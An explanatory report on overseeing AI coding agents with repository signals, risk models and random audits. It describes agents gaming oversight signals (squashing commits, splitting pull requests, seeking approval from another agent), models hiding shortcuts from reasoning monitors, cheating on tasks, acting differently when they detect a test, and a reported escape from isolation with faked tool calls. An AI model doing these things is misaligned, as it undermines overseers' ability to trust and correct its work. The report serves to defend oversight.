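Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, freezes changes during live events such as American football games. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, developed a model to decide which changes could safely go ahead. Unlike Meta's score, it is not yet in production. They linked incident reports to 149 risky changes and compared these with 2,831 safe ones, using 28 measures of each change and the files it touched. They left out the developer's experience and the files' history of defects, partly for privacy and partly so the model would work on new projects.

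The best model had a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788, so it flagged about 117 of the 149 risky changes, with about nine false alarms. The table shows its results with different groups of measures.

| Measures used | F1 |
|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.846 |
| All except the size of the change | 0.848 |
| Only the structure of the files, such as length and complexity | 0.809 |
| Only style violations and the type of change | 0.743 |
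| Only the size of the change | 0.565 |

Kurup and colleagues conclude that complexity predicts risk much better than the amount of code changed. Their method may have understated how well size predicts risk, though. They averaged the measures over the files in a change, so editing 50 lines in each of ten files would look much like editing 50 lines in one. They also used a language model to extract the measures, and its values correlated at only 0.73 with those from ordinary scripts.

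The overall accuracy is probably overstated as well. The team ignored dates when splitting the changes into training and test sets, as Kamei and colleagues did in 2013. The model might also have learned to recognise particular files. If a 2,314-line file with 48 functions had caused incidents in the training data, those numbers could identify it in the test data. That would favour measures of file structure, and might help explain why a simple logistic regression reached an F1 of only 0.145. A test on later changes would show how much of the advantage remains.

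Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the changes and a few examples but no fine-tuning, had almost the same recall as the best model but a precision of only 0.157. This is consistent with Meta's results, where language models caught fewer incidents than the regression until Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned them to predict risk. Even without fine-tuning, newer models may do better.

The Prime Video study didn't test features of the author, so it can't show how much features of the change add to them. Kurup and colleagues suggest that adding author data may not be worth the effort, but their comparison only removed measures of the change and the code. Meta's results are more informative. Mockus and colleagues found that the author's earlier work on the same files added almost nothing once they had accounted for past incidents, churn and the other inputs. But the 2024 regression kept two measures of the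 author's experience, so those measures may have added a little.

A rule based only on the author would be much simpler. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported, citing the Financial Times, that after a series of outages, Amazon began requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents it had discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code.

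Kurup and colleagues argue that their measures still apply to AI-generated code, since complexity can be measured whoever wrote it. But the measures may not predict failures in agent code as well as they do in human code. An agent might handle a complicated file more reliably than a person and still make mistakes in simple code that depends on an unwritten rule. Testing this would require comparing incident rates for agent and human changes with the same risk score, and neither company has published those rates.

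## Whether repository signals can help oversee coding agents

A company whose agents open thousands of pull requests a week can't have people read them all closely. This is an example of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI work when there is too much of it, or it is too hard, for people to check directly. A team could use churn, ownership and review coverage to choose which changes people should read, to track how each agent version performs, or to certify that some changes are safe to merge unread. A signal can help choose what to read if it beats picking changes at random, but certifying a change requires much stronger evidence because nobody will read it before it is merged.

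### What an oversight signal has to do

A useful signal has to take much less effort than the reviews it replaces, and it has to arrive before the code does any harm. Two-week churn arrives too late. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified came within a week of the merge, before two-week churn could be measured. A file's churn over the previous three months is available as soon as an agent opens a pull request.

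The signal also has to rank risky changes above safe ones, and keep doing so when a new model replaces the old one. It shouldn't improve just because an agent has packaged the same code differently. It should also catch the rare failures that do most of the damage, which may have little in common with the everyday bugs that researchers usually count.

| Requirement | Churn | Ownership | Review coverage |
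|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Yes, from Git alone | Only if the history identifies agents | Only if the record separates authors, prompters, other people and machines |
| Arrives before harm | Yes for a file's past churn, no for two-week churn | Yes | Yes, at the merge |
| Ranks risk well | Yes in human code; in agent code, recent changes help predict further changes, but nobody has shown that they predict bugs | Mixed in human code, untested on bugs in agent code | Weakly in human code; one borderline link to rework in agent code |
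| Holds across new models | Untested | Doubtful, since it assumes an author who learns | Doubtful, since people may read less as they come to trust agents |
| Resists gaming | Fairly well for past churn, badly for a change's own churn | Badly | Badly |
| Catches rare, severe failures | Adds a little to Meta's risk model | Not shown | Not shown |

Churn is the most useful signal, mainly because a file's past churn depends on the file and not on who changes it next. A payment module that has needed constant repair for a year is probably hard for any agent to work on. This advantage could fade as agents make more of the edits, since much of a file's churn would then reflect an older agent's habits.

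### Directing human attention

Suppose a team's agents merge 200 pull requests a week and people have time to read 40 of them closely. At the 4.5% rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, nine of the 200 would need a fix within a month. A random 40 would include 1.8 of those nine on average. If the team instead chose 40 pull requests with three commits each, and just under 7% of these needed a fix, the 40 would include about 2.8 that did.

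Using repository signals to choose which changes to review is worthwhile if it takes no extra effort and helps the team find even one more fault a week. Choosing a sound change does little harm, because the team is no worse off than if it had chosen at random. This is the strongest argument for using repository signals, and it doesn't depend on knowing why they work.

The argument against ranking changes is that reading more of one kind means reading less of another. A one-line edit to a rarely changed file will almost never reach the top of the list. If a new agent is good at difficult files and careless with simple ones, the ranking could be worse than random selection, and the team wouldn't find out because it had stopped reading the simple changes. Choosing 30 of the 40 changes by score and ten at random would give up some of the gain but expose a problem like this.

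### Predicting review effort

Another way to direct attention is to predict how much work a pull request will cause its reviewers. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, using 33,707 agent pull requests from AIDev. They added up the reviews and comments on each one and counted the top 20% as high-effort. They then tried to identify the high-effort ones with a model that used information available when the agent opened the pull request, such as which agent wrote it, the number of lines and files changed, the file types and the length of the description.

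| Test | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Later pull requests | All the submission facts | 0.96 |
| Later pull requests | Size of the change only | 0.93 |
| Repositories the model had not seen | All the submission facts | 0.83 |
| Repositories the model had not seen | Size of the change only | 0.65 |
| Repositories the model had not seen | CodeBERT, reading the text of the description | 0.52 |

A maintainer who looked at only the 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted effort would find 69% of the high-effort ones. For a project that has used agents for some time, pull request size alone predicts effort nearly as well. For a project that is new to the model, performance would probably be closer to 0.83.

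Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, had much less success with the same dataset. Their models explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. Their task was harder, because they were predicting whether a pull request would get nine comments or six, not just whether it would be in the top fifth. They also left out pull requests whose comments they couldn't link reliably, which may have removed many easy cases that had no discussion. They point out that effort depends on things the patch doesn't show, such as whether a reviewer is free, and recommend using such models only as advice.

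Even a perfect prediction of effort would not show whether code is reliable. Ben's missing equals sign in the free-shipping rule would have counted as very low effort, since a reviewer could have approved the one-character change in seconds. A sound change can also attract forty comments because people disagree about names.

The measure also depends on what reviewers chose to do. In the data that Dao and colleagues used, projects merged 28.3% of agent pull requests within a minute of their opening. The median one changed 68 lines, which would take about 20 minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. These quick merges count as low effort whether the code was good or nobody read it. If a team merged every change predicted to be "low effort" without reading it, the prediction would come true, because unread changes get no comments. Retraining the model on those changes would then reinforce its predictions.

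Across projects, changes that take more review effort may even be less likely to need a fix later. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' pooled data, the agent pull requests that later needed a fix had fewer review items. A company that ranked changes from all its projects by predicted effort could therefore send its reviewers to the projects that already review carefully, and away from the ones where bugs get through.

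Predicted effort is still useful for planning. A maintainer can use it to decide which pull requests to leave until they have a free afternoon, or which ones an agent should break up. Dao and colleagues say that catching subtle logic bugs would need a different kind of model.

### Gaming the signals

A coding agent can change the signals used to oversee it without improving its code. If a team announces that pull requests with three or more commits will get a second reviewer, an agent that needed six attempts can squash them into one commit before submitting, which removes the warning but leaves the code the same. If large changes get the extra review, the agent can split 600 lines into six pull requests of 100. It can keep two-week churn low by leaving a clumsy function alone and writing another beside it, and it can raise review coverage by asking a second agent for approval.

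An agent that has learned to get its work merged quickly, or a developer with a target to meet, could develop these habits without intending to deceive anyone, just by repeating what worked.

The signals in the effort models would also become less reliable if maintainers acted on them. Dao and colleagues found that agents were less likely to abandon a pull request if its description contained a plan, which they detected by searching for words such as "plan:" or "steps:". They propose that maintainers quickly reject complex pull requests that lack one. If maintainers did that, agents would soon add these words to every description, and the words would no longer be good evidence of a plan.

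The studies of agent code can't show whether agents squash or split work to improve a score because, as far as anyone reported, the projects they examined had no such score. A single commit isn't evidence of gaming, since many projects squash every pull request for tidiness. But people have rewritten Git history to meet a requirement, as one pair of students did in Pinto and colleagues' class, and agents do game other kinds of scoring. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, which is also a reason not to treat an agent's description of its own change as evidence.

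The nearest evidence on what happens when training penalises a visible trace is about written reasoning, so it applies to repositories only by analogy. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

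- Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1). Someone monitoring only the wording would have concluded that the model was improving. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less. It may not have caused the rise in shortcuts, which can happen in training without it.

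Like the wording, churn and commit counts are traces of a problem, and an agent can remove them without fixing the problem. But the cases differ in two ways. First, Google's penalty changed the model through training, whereas a target on a company's dashboard affects an agent only through its instructions and its users. Second, squashing commits removes only a hint about where to look, because the faulty code remains and a reviewer can find the fault by reading it.

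A team can keep that hint useful by not making it a target and by measuring things the agent can't rewrite. For example, the hosting site's push log will often show that a branch went through six versions even if the final history has one commit, and a file's past incidents are even harder to alter.

### Keeping a record for each agent version

A team can detect that a new version of a coding agent is worse than the old one by recording how often each version's changes are reverted or need a fix. This uses outcomes rather than indirect signs of quality, and it doesn't require predicting anything about a single change. Meta's RADAR already relies on something similar for its runbooks.

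The team first has to know which version of the agent wrote which code. The signed record that Kainan and Hershman propose has separate fields for the model the team requested and the model that did the work, because a request for a general model name may go to a particular dated release. The record must also give the version of the software the agent runs in, which seems wise, since the same model can produce worse code if an update stops it from running the tests.

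The main objection is still that small teams rarely merge enough changes to compare two versions of an agent before both are obsolete. Larger companies could do it. The company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied averaged 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could collect enough changes within weeks if one version wrote most of them.

Comparisons between versions of an agent can also mislead if the tasks change. Developers who trust a new version will give it harder tasks, so its revert rate may rise even if it is better than the old version at every task. Fixed sets of tasks avoid this problem but have other weaknesses, as the next figures show.

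### Recalibrating for each model

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, started publishing cheating rates for agents. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up disk space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

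Cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even related models differ greatly, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheating in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. These estimates are rough (the interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%).

The table shows how this affects a hypothetical risk score that flags 60% of the changes in which an agent cheated and 10% of the honest ones, whichever model wrote them. It covers four of the models, using Gray Swan's rates as if they held for a team's own work.

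| Model | Cheating rate | Flagged changes that involve cheating | Unflagged changes that involve cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 20% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 50% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 91% | 43% |

The score separates cheating from honest work equally well in every row, but the share of unflagged changes that are bad differs greatly between the first row and the last. A team that set its thresholds while using Opus 5.5 and then switched to Gemini 3.8 Flash would merge more than 20 times as many bad changes for the same number of unflagged ones. Cheating is probably rarer in everyday work, since most tasks don't offer a convenient way to cheat, but the same problem arises with any fault whose frequency varies between models.

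A team can't simply use the published rates to correct its score, because some models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it describes as tentative, in one environment built to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% of runs when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). If the result holds up, a model could score well in a test it recognises and do worse at work, so the team would need outcomes from its own repositories to recalibrate.

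### Certifying that code is safe

The best argument for certifying some changes is that teams already merge code without reading it. At the company in He, Agarwal and colleagues' study, 32% of pull requests had no human review by the end. A written rule for which changes may skip review, based on a score and a track record, is easier to check and correct than thousands of individual decisions made in a hurry.

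But even a signal that ranks changes well can certify them as safe only if the failure rate among those it marks safe is low and stays low when the next model writes the code. No one has shown that any of the three signals meets this standard for agent code. A "low risk" label may also lead people to skim changes they would otherwise have read.

Automated review is the usual safeguard, and it probably helps, but it is less reassuring when the same model writes the code, reviews it and later repairs it. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, and a reviewer with independent weaknesses would miss 20 of them. If half of the mistakes come from a wrong assumption about how a library rounds prices, a reviewer that shares the assumption would miss all 50 of those and 20% of the rest, or 60 in total.

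When code rests on a false assumption that the reviewer shares, the repository's history looks excellent until a customer reports a problem, such as a wrong total. Every change was reviewed, but the reviewer had no objections and nobody rewrote anything because no one with a different view had looked at the code. Even after the customer's report, the same model may patch that one case and leave the false assumption in place everywhere else.

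How often this happens is unclear. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a related finding that people reviewing with AI help report more minor problems but no more serious ones. That finding is about people using AI, not a model checking itself, but it suggests that an automated reviewer that reports many problems isn't necessarily finding the serious ones. A direct test would plant the same faults in many changes, have models from the same family and from other families review them, and count how often they miss the same faults.

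Deliberate faults are harder to detect. When repository signals work, it is because honest mistakes tend to happen where code is confusing, unfamiliar or unchecked. Someone who wants to insert a fault has no reason to put it in such code, and can make the change look ordinary. The fault could come from an attacker who has slipped instructions into something the agent reads, or from the agent itself. Kainan and Hershman note that hostile instructions or a malicious tool can alter a change and leave no sign in the diff.

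They also describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An independent review found that agents had faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. The evaluation tested hacking ability rather than routine programming, so we can infer little from it about how often a coding agent would sabotage its own work. But the faked calls show that a log is weak evidence if the agent can influence what goes into it. Detecting deliberate faults therefore depends on reading and testing the code, limiting what agents can reach, and keeping logs where agents can't edit them.

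### Testing the score with random audits

A team can check whether the changes its score rated safe really are safe by having reviewers thoroughly examine a random sample of them and count the faults. The team should draw the sample after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't prepare for it. Including some high-risk changes, without telling the reviewers which are which, would help them stay alert and show whether the score ranks changes correctly.

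If the auditors find nothing wrong in 3,000 changes, how high could the real fault rate be? With a rate of *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean audits in a row is (1 − *p*)^3000. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.001, or about 0.1%

When no audit finds a fault, the bound is about three divided by the number of audits, so 300 audits give about 1% and 30,000 give about 0.01%. One fault in the 3,000 audits would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

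All of this assumes that auditors catch every fault, but they will miss some. In Oertel, Klünder and Hebig's experiment, people found 67% of the errors planted in short pieces of unfamiliar code. If auditors did equally well, the bound after 3,000 clean audits would be 0.15%, and it would be higher for large or complicated changes. A team can estimate its own auditors' detection rate by planting known faults in copies of some sampled changes.

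Even a bound of 0.1% may be too high, since it would allow up to 100 faults among 100,000 changes. In Meta's test data, only 0.17% of all changes caused an incident, though the two rates aren't directly comparable because most faults never become incidents. A company would also want a much lower bound for code that handles payments than for code that generates an internal report.

At half an hour each, 3,000 audits would take 1,500 hours, or most of a year for one engineer. A large company that merges tens of thousands of agent changes a month could easily spare that time. A team with 50 safe-rated changes a week would need 60 weeks even if it audited every one, so it would do better to keep reading every change and skip the certificate.

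The count of clean audits also has to restart with each new agent version, because audits of the old version are weak evidence about its replacement. A team could sensibly let a new version merge only a narrow class of changes unread at first, such as corrections to comments. The team could then widen the class as audits accumulate, perhaps after 300 and again after 3,000, provided that it also samples the new kinds of change.

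Audits would also give researchers fault data they lack, because an auditor's verdict doesn't depend on a user noticing the bug or on SZZ tracing it correctly. If the team recorded churn, ownership and review coverage for every audited change, it could test whether these signals predict faults in agent code. It would need to audit plenty of high-risk changes, because the test can't work on a sample with no faults.

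Random audits measure how common faults are, but they are poor at catching a particular fault. If one of 100,000 changes contains a deliberate weakness, a random audit of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including it. Where even one such change would be intolerable, people still have to read and test every change, including those with the lowest scores.
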